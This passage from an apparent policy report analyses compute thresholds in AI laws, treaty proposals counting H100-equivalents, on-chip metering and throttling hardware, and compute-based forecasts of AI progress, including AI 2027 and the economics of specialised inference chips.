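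The European total excludes several other uses of compute, including evaluations, failed experiments, the training of reward models that grade a model's answers, and the generation of synthetic data that anyone can access. The Commission also excludes the training of a parent model used in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. A developer could use 10²⁶ operations to train a large model and then distil it into a small one with 10²⁴. The small model's total would include the compute used to generate the parent's text for it, but none of the compute used to train the parent.

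The California and New York laws list fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the compute to be counted, but don't mention generating synthetic data before training begins. Because their definitions use the words "shall include", the list may not be complete, and a developer close to the threshold would have to guess whether to count that compute. New York's original bill also covered some distilled models, but the amended law dropped that provision.

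### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Counting operations correctly helps regulators only if the total is a good guide to risk. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that it is a poor one. Better data and training methods have repeatedly allowed small models to overtake much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Tools, step-by-step reasoning and repeated attempts improve a finished model while adding little or nothing to its training compute. Researchers also can't reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, so there is no particular reason for danger to begin at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Hooker preferred thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and used together with other measures of risk.

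Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), accept that compute is an imperfect proxy but defend it as a first filter because it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can in principle check it. Test results are available only after a model exists, and the number of users only after release. In their view, crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and the precautions required of the developer should depend on what the examination finds.

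Hooker mainly criticises compute as a measure of risk, and Heim and Koessler don't use it as one, so their remaining disagreement is about how many dangerous models a compute filter would let through. Fast inference chips strengthen Hooker's case on this point. If a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations gets a hundred attempts at each problem, it may solve problems that a larger model would not solve in one, and the extra attempts don't add to its legal compute total. On GPUs they might be too slow or expensive for most users, but a chip that generates thousands of tokens a second makes them practical.

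It matters less that a filter misses some models if officials have another way to reach them. The European Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, can designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. That power would cover the sparse model, the analogue one and the model that makes a hundred attempts. But officials have to find out about the model first, which may not happen until it is in use.

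California has no equivalent. From 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only legislators can change it. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Heim and Koessler argue that compute meets both criteria, so a different measure would have to do well on them too.

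The limits also need regular revision. Ansari cites estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest runs go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in about 20 months, and a limit meant for a handful of models soon covers many. Ansari also cites a recommendation to raise the EU's limit to 10²⁶. That limit would work as a filter for the very largest models, but more of the efficient models could then be covered only by designation.

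For now, Heim and Koessler have the stronger argument on digital chips, where total training compute is hard to reduce without giving up something useful. But their defence works much better in Europe than in California, because Europe can correct the filter's mistakes model by model.

### Treaties that count H100-equivalents

All these laws rely on developers to report their own training compute. A government that doesn't trust a rival's companies would want something it can inspect, and chips are easier to find than calculations. Ansari surveys proposals for an international AI agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would combine chip registries with limits on how many operations each chip may perform.

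One detailed draft comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s running for a year at 40% of their 16-bit peak perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so an owner who stayed within the monitoring threshold would need about five years to reach the training limit.

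For other chips, everything depends on how the parties calculate an H100-equivalent. The table assumes they use peak 8-bit arithmetic, as Epoch AI does.

| Chip | Number allowed without monitoring | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB |
| Nvidia H20 | 106 | 10,176 GB |
| Groq 3 | 26 | 13 GB |
| IBM NorthPole | 152 | 34 GB |
| Taalas HC1 | 116 at most | Fixed in the circuit |

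A limit on peak arithmetic works for training. The 106 H20s have the same total arithmetic as 16 H100s, so they can't reach 10²⁴ operations any sooner. But the H20s have eight times the memory bandwidth and could generate text up to eight times as fast. If the parties also wanted to limit inference, perhaps because reinforcement learning now relies on it so heavily, they would need a second limit on memory bandwidth or capacity.

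The same formula is unnecessarily strict on some chips. A cluster of 117 HC1 cards would need monitoring even though it can run only a small model from 2024 and can't train a new one. A cluster of Groq 3 chips reaches the limit before it can hold even a 14-billion-parameter model at one byte per weight. But 152 NorthPole cards are more than enough for the 8-billion-parameter model that IBM fitted on 84 cards.

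The definition of an AI chip could leave bigger gaps. If it excludes ordinary processors, an owner could match the peak computing rate of 16 H100s with 84 of the 64-core server CPUs described earlier, and large data centres contain many thousands of CPUs. Training on them would be slow and awkward, so a determined government is more likely than a company to use this gap. Analogue chips have no agreed computing rate, so a treaty would have to assign them one.

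Such a treaty would require fairly little of chip makers. They would have to disclose each chip's peak rate, which start-ups such as Taalas and Etched don't publish, and tell inspectors who bought the chips. Inspectors would have the harder job of finding undeclared clusters.

Power consumption is one way to find them, though it gives only a rough idea of what a cluster can do. Huawei's CloudMatrix needs 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 rack for the same arithmetic, so an inspector who mistook one for the other would misjudge its computing capacity by that factor. Ansari adds that no published study has measured how often inspectors using power readings would mistake other heavy computing for AI training. Software that classifies workloads does better. It identified training with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but the users weren't trying to disguise their workloads. It also relies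 on signals such as memory bandwidth and the share of multiply-accumulate instructions, which may be quite different on a systolic array or a hard-wired chip.

### Building the meter into the chip

If chips recorded their use in a form that owners couldn't falsify, inspectors wouldn't have to infer it from the outside. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated on-chip metering as still needing research and development. On-chip metering has three main designs.

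The cheapest option would adapt counters that the H100 already has. They track floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, but engineers built them for debugging, and the chip's firmware has access to them. They might be good enough for a cloud company that is cooperating with its own government, but a hostile operator could alter the readings.

A stronger design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip needs a new signed licence when the allowance runs out. Each block uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

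The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It places a separate guarantee processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that is meant to disable the device if anyone tampers with it. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can count operations, enforce limits and prove to outsiders what the chip has done. *Part III* of a series on the idea (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how rival governments might come to trust it. They could design the parts jointly and justify each choice to one another. Or each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. This second option might raise the cost of the security from about 5% of the chip's price to 10%.

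Chip makers would have to give up much of their control. Aarne and Petrie suggest permanent inspectors and cameras in the factories, production machines that make only the approved security processor, and random allocation of finished devices to customers. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. If a manufacturer had compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If it had compromised only one, the chance would be 0.1%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against secret training, which takes many chips, but offers almost no protection against theft of a model's weights, which may take only one compromised device.

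Much of this work assumes something like a GPU. Mediating all of a chip's traffic will slow it down somewhat, and Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much. The slowdown could be especially large for Groq's chips, whose compiler schedules every transfer to the clock cycle and leaves no time for a processor to pause and inspect the data. Cerebras would need an enclosure around a whole wafer and its power and cooling equipment. Analogue arrays have no floating-point operations to count, but a meter could record how often the chip activates each array and multiply by the array's size. On HC1, counting tokens would be enough, because every token goes through the same calculation with the same weights, except for attention, which takes more computation as the context grows.

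*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes letting an authorised person slow down an AI system that seems to be misbehaving without shutting off the whole chip. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting the cache that all the cores share to an eighth of its size slowed prefill by 80% and barely affected decode. Making the same cache respond eight times more slowly did the reverse. The circuits would be tiny, and a regulator might value being able to slow one stage and not the other. But the mechanism depends closely on the type of chip. Groq deliberately left such caches out of its chips, so its engineers would have to find a different part to slow down.

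Specialisation therefore means more work for both chip designers and inspectors. Nvidia could design one secure meter and use it in most of the world's AI chips, but Google, Amazon, Huawei, Cerebras, Groq and Etched would each have to adapt it to their own hardware, and inspectors would have to check every version. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips in use had them. Even the shortest timeline is five and a half years, and the scheme is possible only because chipmaking is concentrated in a few factories, which may not be true for much longer than that.

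Existing chips would need separate treatment for years. Aarne and Petrie would register them, along with data centres and chip factories, and have governments periodically renegotiate which chips count as relevant to AI. They expect that small amounts of computing power would always escape oversight, but that this wouldn't matter much if the aim is to govern the most powerful models. That assumption is fair for today's neuromorphic and analogue chips. But if analogue chips became able to run large models, a registry that listed only advanced factories would miss the older factories that could make those chips.

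## Compute-based forecasts of AI capability

Forecasters often predict AI progress from computing power because chip orders and data-centre plans show, years ahead, roughly how much of it developers will have. Research ideas have no comparable early indicator. Specialised chips make these forecasts harder because forecasters have to add up chips that are good at different things and judge how much a developer gains when only part of its work becomes cheaper.

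### From spending to capability

A typical forecast multiplies three quantities:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The first two give physical compute, which is the number of operations a developer can afford. Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance the developer gets from each operation. If a new training method reaches last year's performance with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled, and the same chips are twice as useful.

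In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects the leading AI company's spending on compute to grow about 2.4-fold a year and operations per dollar about 1.4-fold, so its physical compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI's growth, estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying the growth in physical compute by this gain, effective compute would grow nearly tenfold a year.

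The forecaster then needs a trend that links effective compute to capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one measure of capability, and combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. If effective compute grew tenfold a year over the same period, each tenfold increase corresponded to a gain of 14 points. A developer expecting 100 times as much effective compute could then forecast a gain of 28 points.

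This last step is the least reliable. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Growth in chip sales was slowing at about that time. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A forecaster who looked only at chips would have expected capability to grow more slowly. Some of the acceleration may be a delayed effect of the 2023 surge, since developers need time to install chips and train on them. But the acceleration also coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which changed how developers used their chips.

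The trend has since steepened again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and growth of 14 points a year from there would give about 169 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five points, or four months, ahead of that projection.

### The AI 2027 forecast and what followed

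AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon surpass human researchers. Its computing figures come from Dean's forecast, which estimates global AI computing power from chip production instead of budgets. Dean expects the area of AI chips produced to grow 1.65-fold a year, limited by the supply of advanced packaging and HBM, and performance per square millimetre to grow 1.35-fold a year. Total computing power would then grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

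The table compares some of Dean's projections with later estimates, nearly all from Epoch AI. The Decoder reported that the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by early January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies about 5 million at the start of that year. The figure for Anthropic's spending comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

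| | Dean, April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million | About 5 million |
| Added during 2025 | 11 million | About 10 million |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | Just over 15 million |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 40 million, if recent growth continued |
| China's share | About 12% | About 10% |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $40 billion | Almost $40 billion a year (Anthropic, third quarter) |

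Dean started with too high a figure and projected too little growth, so the two errors have largely cancelled out. The estimate for the end of 2026 is a simple extrapolation. If chip companies added 2.5 times as much computing capacity as in 2025, they added 25 million H100-equivalents, which brings the total to 40 million. This estimate may be somewhat low, since Epoch AI expected Nvidia alone to produce 23 million this year. The figures for China aren't quite comparable, because Dean's figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

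Training runs are harder to check. Dean's scenario has a run of 10²⁷ FLOP ending in May 2025, followed by runs of 4 × 10²⁷ in February 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ in March 2027. The largest run in Epoch AI's estimates is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half of Dean's first figure. Developers seldom publish the compute used to train newer models, so the later runs may or may not be on schedule.

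The scenario's most dramatic predictions, such as AI systems that outperform the best human programmers, are for 2027, so nobody can check them yet. Dean calls the forecast of how companies will divide their compute a best guess, and is more confident about how many chips the world will have. The chip forecast has done well so far, but that is little evidence for the rest of the scenario.

### Specialised chips in the scenario

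Dean expected leading AI companies to design their own inference chips in 2027. In the forecast, a typical chip has 60 times the H100's die area, 100 times its arithmetic speed, 200 times its memory bandwidth and 17.8 TB of HBM. It costs $600,000, or $3,000 for each H100's worth of bandwidth, compared with about $19,000 in Dean's estimate for an Nvidia GPU of the same year.

Yet these chips barely change the forecast of the world's stock of AI compute. Dean assumes that by 2027 the average new chip will be 2.4 times as efficient as the H100, compared with 2.2 times on the existing trend. This 9% difference equals about three and a half months of ordinary progress in chip efficiency. Specialised chips matter more in the part of the forecast about running AI researchers, because Dean calculates that part in memory bandwidth.

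Dean's example has a model with 10 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, or 5 TB. One of the specialised chips can hold the model and 11 TB of key-value caches, enough for 440 copies working at once. To generate one token for every copy, the chip must read all 16 TB, which it can do 45 times a second. A thousand chips could therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. The company could instead spread each model over ten chips and run ten copies on each group. Each group would read 5.3 TB per token at 7,200 TB/s, so a thousand chips would run 1,000 copies at about 1,350 tokens a second. The fast copies would produce about a fifteenth as many tokens in total. The value of the chips therefore depends on whether research needs many slow copies or a few fast ones, which can't be determined from the number of chips.

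Specialised inference hardware arrived sooner than Dean expected, and from different companies. Nvidia had Groq 3 racks in full production by August 2026. Ordinary GPUs also gained memory bandwidth faster than Dean expected. He forecast 19.2 TB/s for a GPU in wide use in 2027, but Nvidia's Rubin, which began shipping in 2026, has 22 TB/s. However, Rubin has 288 GB of memory, well short of the 768 GB he expected.

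### What one chip counts for

H100-equivalents usually compare chips by arithmetic speed, but comparing them by memory bandwidth or capacity can give very different results. A Groq 3 equals 0.6 H100s by arithmetic speed (1,200 versus 1,979 TFLOP/s) and 45 by memory bandwidth (150 versus 3.35 TB/s). The table gives each chip's value in H100s.

| | By peak arithmetic | By memory bandwidth | By memory capacity |
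|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8i | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Groq 3 | 0.6 | 45 | 0.006 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The choice of unit makes little difference for the TPU, because Google increased its arithmetic speed and bandwidth by about the same proportion. It changes the H20's value by a factor of eight and Groq 3's by a factor of more than seventy.

Dean's stock includes only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000 and a performance density of at least 4. It would leave out the H20, which meets neither threshold. A million H20s would have added only about 1% to the world's stock at the start of 2026.

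Measuring every chip by bandwidth instead would create a worse problem. In Dean's bandwidth table, one Cerebras WSE-3 equals 5,800 H100s, although it has only about half an H100's memory. Suppose about 2.5 million Groq 3 chips replaced a tenth of a stock of 15 million H100s, with total arithmetic unchanged. The stock's total bandwidth would rise more than eightfold, to that of about 124 million H100s, but the Groq chips together would have only as much memory as 15,500 H100s. They could run a few models very quickly for a limited number of users, so a forecaster who took the bandwidth figure as an eightfold rise in inference capacity would be badly wrong.

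*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes a better measure, Epoch AI's new Inference Performance Index. It estimates how much work a chip can do on a set workload, taking into account memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that, by this index, Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the H100's capacity for agentic work, in which a model takes many steps and rereads a long context. The GB300's 8-bit arithmetic speed is only about 2.5 times the H100's.

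Bandwidth alone can't explain that result, because the GB300 has only about 2.4 times as much as the H100. The connections between chips explain part of it. A GB300 in a rack of 72 linked GPUs has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300, which uses the same generation of silicon in groups of eight. A larger group can spread one copy of a big model across more chips, leaving more memory for users' caches. Extra memory, lower precision and better software probably explain the remaining 13-fold gap between the B300 and the H100.

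Global forecasts also change depending on whether they measure inference or arithmetic capacity. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) calculated from chip sales that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If both rates lasted for two years, inference capacity would grow 21-fold and arithmetic capacity less than sevenfold.

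The number of tokens a given stock of chips can produce varies widely with prompt length. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens. The study initially assumed perfect hardware, then used results from real tests to lower its estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

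The same study found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and inference capacity about 3.4-fold. If these rates are right, a developer can't assume that all of next year's chips will be available for research. The comparison is rough because token counts combine tokens from small and large models.

### What a tenfold saving is worth

A specialised chip usually makes only part of a developer's work cheaper. The effect on the whole follows from a formula that engineers call Amdahl's law:

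gain in output per dollar = 1 ÷ ((1 − share affected) + share affected ÷ improvement)

If the work that accounts for 60% of a developer's computing costs becomes ten times cheaper, what used to cost a dollar now costs 46 cents, with 40 cents going to the unchanged work and 6 cents to the rest. The developer's output per dollar rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.46, or about 2.2.

A forecaster can convert this gain into time by calculating how long the existing trend would take to produce it. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, a 2.2-fold gain takes log 2.17 ÷ log 4 = 0.56 years, or just under seven months. The table varies both inputs. Each cell gives the gain in output per dollar, followed by the equivalent number of months at fourfold annual growth.

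| Share of cost affected | 2 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 (1.4 months) | 1.4 (2.7 months) | 1.4 (3.1 months) |
| 60% | 1.4 (3.1 months) | 2.2 (6.7 months) | 2.5 (7.8 months) |
| 90% | 1.8 (5.2 months) | 5.3 (14.4 months) | 9.2 (19.2 months) |

If a chip handles work that accounts for 60% of the cost, making it 100 times cheaper instead of 10 adds only about a month to the time gained. Extending a chip that is 10 times cheaper to work that accounts for 90% of the cost more than doubles the time gained. The share of a developer's work that the chip can do therefore matters more to a forecast than a start-up's claim of a hundredfold saving.

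The time saved by the 2.2-fold gain also depends on the rate of background growth. The gain saves four months if growth is tenfold a year, but more than thirteen if it is twofold. Dean expects growth in chip production to fall from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold after 2027, when AI chips start to use up the capacity of the world's advanced factories. Specialisation would then save more time.

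Measured savings are much smaller than tenfold. In *The Iron(wood) Throne*, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) report tests in which Google's TPUv7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 on a large open model. A 50% gain on 60% of a developer's costs would raise total output by 25%, which is worth about two months.

Forecasts may already include some of the gain from specialised chips. The trend in operations per dollar includes earlier rounds of specialisation, such as the matrix units and low-precision arithmetic that Nvidia added to its GPUs. A forecaster who extends that trend and then adds a bonus for specialised chips may count the same progress twice. The bonus makes sense only if the new chips do better than the trend. Even then, it raises the forecast once, and progress continues at the old rate unless further improvements follow.

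The formula can also give too low an answer, because it assumes that the developer does the same mixture of work as before, only more of it. A developer whose inference becomes ten times cheaper will probably shift towards methods that use a lot of inference. If it kept spending 60% of its budget on inference, it would get ten times as many tokens instead of 2.2 times as many. How much that helps depends on how quickly extra attempts at a problem stop being useful.

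### Inference chips in reinforcement learning

An affected share of 60% is a reasonable guess, even for chips that only run models, because much of a developer's compute goes to inference. In Dean's breakdown for 2026, the leading company spends 28% of its compute on serving customers, 20% on generating synthetic data, 4% on running AI research assistants and 2% on monitoring. Another 40% goes to training, and Dean assigns 60% of that to post-training, which consists largely of reinforcement learning. In the *EfficientRollout* measurements, generating attempts took almost 70% of the time. If that holds for all post-training, generating attempts adds about 17% of the company's compute, which brings inference to 71%. Part of that is reading prompts, which a chip built for decode would not make much cheaper, so the affected share should be somewhat below 71%.

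Training would benefit too. With 60% of training compute in post-training and 70% of that spent on having the model write attempts at problems, a tenfold saving on the writing would apply to 42% of training compute. The developer could do 1.6 times as much training for the same money, a gain worth about four months. In Dean's scenario, post-training takes up 95% of training compute by late 2027, which would raise the gain to 2.5-fold, or nearly eight months.

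Speed can matter separately from cost, because each round of attempts in reinforcement learning builds on the one before. If each attempt takes 50,000 tokens and the chips generate 50 tokens a second for each attempt, a round takes about 17 minutes to generate, and a thousand rounds take 11.6 days for generation alone. Buying more of the same chips allows more attempts per round but doesn't make the rounds much shorter. Chips that generate 1,000 tokens a second for each attempt would cut the generation time for a thousand rounds to about 14 hours. A forecast based on total FLOP doesn't capture this difference, because both runs use the same number of operations.

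This job requires inference chips that can load new weights, because the weights change after each round. Groq and Cerebras chips can do this, but Taalas's HC1 is hard-wired, so it could only generate data from a fixed model. Developers can let the inference chips run a slightly out-of-date model while the training chips finish the next update, which keeps both busy but makes the attempts less useful.

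### How far specialisation can go

In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University argued that gains from specialised chips will run out. They separated the chips' improvement over time into gains from better transistors and gains from better design. If a new chip is 12 times as fast as an old one and its newer manufacturing process alone would have made it eight times as fast, the design contributed a factor of 1.5. They concluded that specialised chips had depended heavily on better transistors. Once manufacturers stop fitting more transistors on a chip, designers have fewer new arrangements to try, and further design work brings smaller gains.

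The argument is strongest where the task never changes. A Bitcoin-mining chip computes one fixed function, so its designers soon find most of the useful shortcuts. AI developers, however, can change the task to suit the chip. For example, they have moved from 16-bit to 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic and redesigned attention so that it needs a smaller cache. Taalas has gone further by hard-wiring a model's weights into the chip.

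These savings are limited. A developer who has gone from 16 bits to 4 can't cut another 12, because a weight needs at least one bit, and a model can be hard-wired only once. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's argument therefore supports forecasts that treat specialisation as a series of one-off gains. It gives little reason to think those gains are already over, particularly for memory and communication, where Li's index still shows large improvements.

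In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth focus on who benefits from specialised chips. They describe a cycle in which better general-purpose processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for still better processors. When progress slows, large users move to specialised chips, leaving less money to improve general-purpose ones. General-purpose chips then improve even more slowly, which pushes more users to leave. Those whose work is too small or too unusual for a specialised chip are left with general-purpose chips that improve slowly.

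Suppose a specialised chip does three times as much work per dollar as a general-purpose one and never improves. If the general-purpose chip gets 40% better each year, it catches up in a little over three years, but at 15% a year it needs almost eight. Slower progress in general-purpose chips therefore gives the specialised chip's developer much longer to recover the design cost.

For AI forecasts, it matters how quickly the chips suited to a given kind of research are improving. Mainstream AI now benefits from rapid improvement because so much money is spent on GPUs. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in a single quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's chips provide over 60% of AI computing power. Methods that don't rely on large matrix multiplications benefit much less from that spending, so a forecast based on GPU prices would be too optimistic about them.

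### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, who later criticised compute thresholds, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea would be better on different machines. Researchers had the main method for training neural networks by the 1980s, but deep networks became the leading approach to image recognition only around 2012, after researchers began to train them on GPUs made for video games. Capsule networks, a later alternative for image recognition, depended on operations that ran poorly on the chips of the time.

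If Hooker is right, compute forecasts are partly self-fulfilling. They work because money, chips and researchers all go to the same kind of model, so their success is little evidence of how fast AI could advance by another route. The chips now in wide use fit this account. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists GPUs, systolic arrays such as Google's TPU, Cerebras's wafers and Groq's processors as the designs that have seen real deployment. They store and move data very differently, but all are digital chips built around matrix multiplication.

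One reply is that model designs also influence chip designs. Etched planned a chip only for transformers, then changed it to run Mamba as well, and Google split its TPU line partly because mixture-of-experts models had changed the data traffic between chips. Researchers can also adapt an idea to the hardware, as Mamba's designers did when they planned its calculation around how a GPU moves data between fast and slow memory.

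These examples counter only part of the argument. Mamba could adapt because its calculation still runs tolerably on a GPU, but nobody knows how many ideas researchers dropped because the calculations ran too poorly on GPUs. That makes Hooker's claim hard to test, but the claim still gives forecasters a good reason to assign some probability to progress that their compute series wouldn't predict.

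### When AI helps to design chips

Cheaper chip design would leave fewer fields stuck on slower general-purpose chips, and the success of research ideas would depend less on whether they suit existing hardware. If a custom chip project costs $75 million, the middle of Etched's estimated range, and the chip saves a fifth of the buyer's computing bill, that bill must be at least $375 million for the buyer to break even. If AI cut the design cost to $7.5 million, a bill of $37.5 million would be enough, and many more companies and research fields could afford their own chip.

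AI systems already do some of this work. Google has used AlphaChip to arrange the blocks of circuitry in several TPU generations, though other researchers have disputed how much better its layouts are than those of existing tools. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that another system, AlphaEvolve, had found unnecessary bits in a TPU's multiplication circuit, and that engineers had removed them in the design of an upcoming chip. AlphaEvolve also made one important piece of Gemini's training software 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by only about 1%, in line with Amdahl's law, because that piece accounted for a small share of the total.

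Better software may help neglected ideas more than better circuits would. An unusual model often runs badly on a GPU because nobody has spent months writing efficient code for it. If an AI system can write that code in a day, researchers can test the idea fairly before anyone pays for a specialised chip.

But design is only one of the costs of a new chip. The factory still needs weeks or months to make it, and a mistake found afterwards can mean paying to make the chip again. Cheaper design also doesn't increase the supply of wafers, packaging or HBM. Dean expects AI to automate much of chip design in 2027 but still adds only the 9% to average chip efficiency by the end of that year. That caution seems right for forecasts over two or three years. Over ten years, cheap design could matter far more, because companies would have time to build whatever factories the new chips needed.

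### A breakthrough outside the transformer

If researchers found a new kind of model that needed a hundredth as many operations as a transformer and ran well on GPUs, each existing chip could do the work of a hundred. With compute growing fourfold a year, developers would gain more than three years of progress in the time it took them to adopt the method, and forecasters who relied on chip counts would have had no warning.

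If the new model ran only on unusual hardware, the effect would come much more slowly. The full SpiNNaker 2 neuromorphic machine now planned would have the peak arithmetic performance of only about 160 H100s. A hundredfold gain would make it equivalent to 16,000. Dean's leading AI company averages 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 250 times as many. If the supply of neuromorphic chips grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI computing power do now, it would take six years to reach 4 million. At the sixfold rate of 2023, it would take about three.

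The delay could be shorter for a chip that existing factories can make. Analogue chips can use older processes that many foundries already run in volume, so a company with a proven design and enough money might expand quickly. That expansion would also be harder to notice, because Epoch AI's count covers the main AI chip companies and wouldn't include this one.

Forecasters would have to treat transformers and the new method separately. They could still use the existing stock of GPUs to predict what transformers could do. For the new method, they would need a separate forecast of chip supply, starting from a very small base, and a separate trend linking compute to capability. They would have only a few small models to estimate that trend from, so the range of possible outcomes would be wide.

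The earliest useful sign would be a series of three or four models, each about ten times larger than the last, that performed as well as transformers trained at the same cost. One impressive small model proves little, because many methods work at small sizes and then stop improving. Researchers could probably train the series on GPUs, even if the method ran inefficiently there, so the evidence might appear before the hardware existed. The spiking language models of 2026 haven't yet shown such scaling. SpikingBrain2.0 started from a fully trained transformer and still scored below it.

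The next sign would be a measurement of energy and speed on a complete system, including memory and data conversion, preferably by someone who doesn't sell the system. Most of the large savings reported for analogue and optical chips still lack such a measurement. The sign after that would be a large prepayment to a foundry for phase-change memory, or a cloud company offering the new chips to customers. Either would show that a buyer with access to private test results believed in the chips. The prepayment would probably come a year or more before the chips were available in quantity.

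Capability scores can also give a warning, but it is ambiguous. If a developer's models rose well above the trend without a matching increase in its chips, the cause could be a new method, but better data, more reinforcement learning or a larger, unreported training run would look the same from outside. Fable 5.2's score is above the old trend line, and none of the evidence about it points to unusual hardware.
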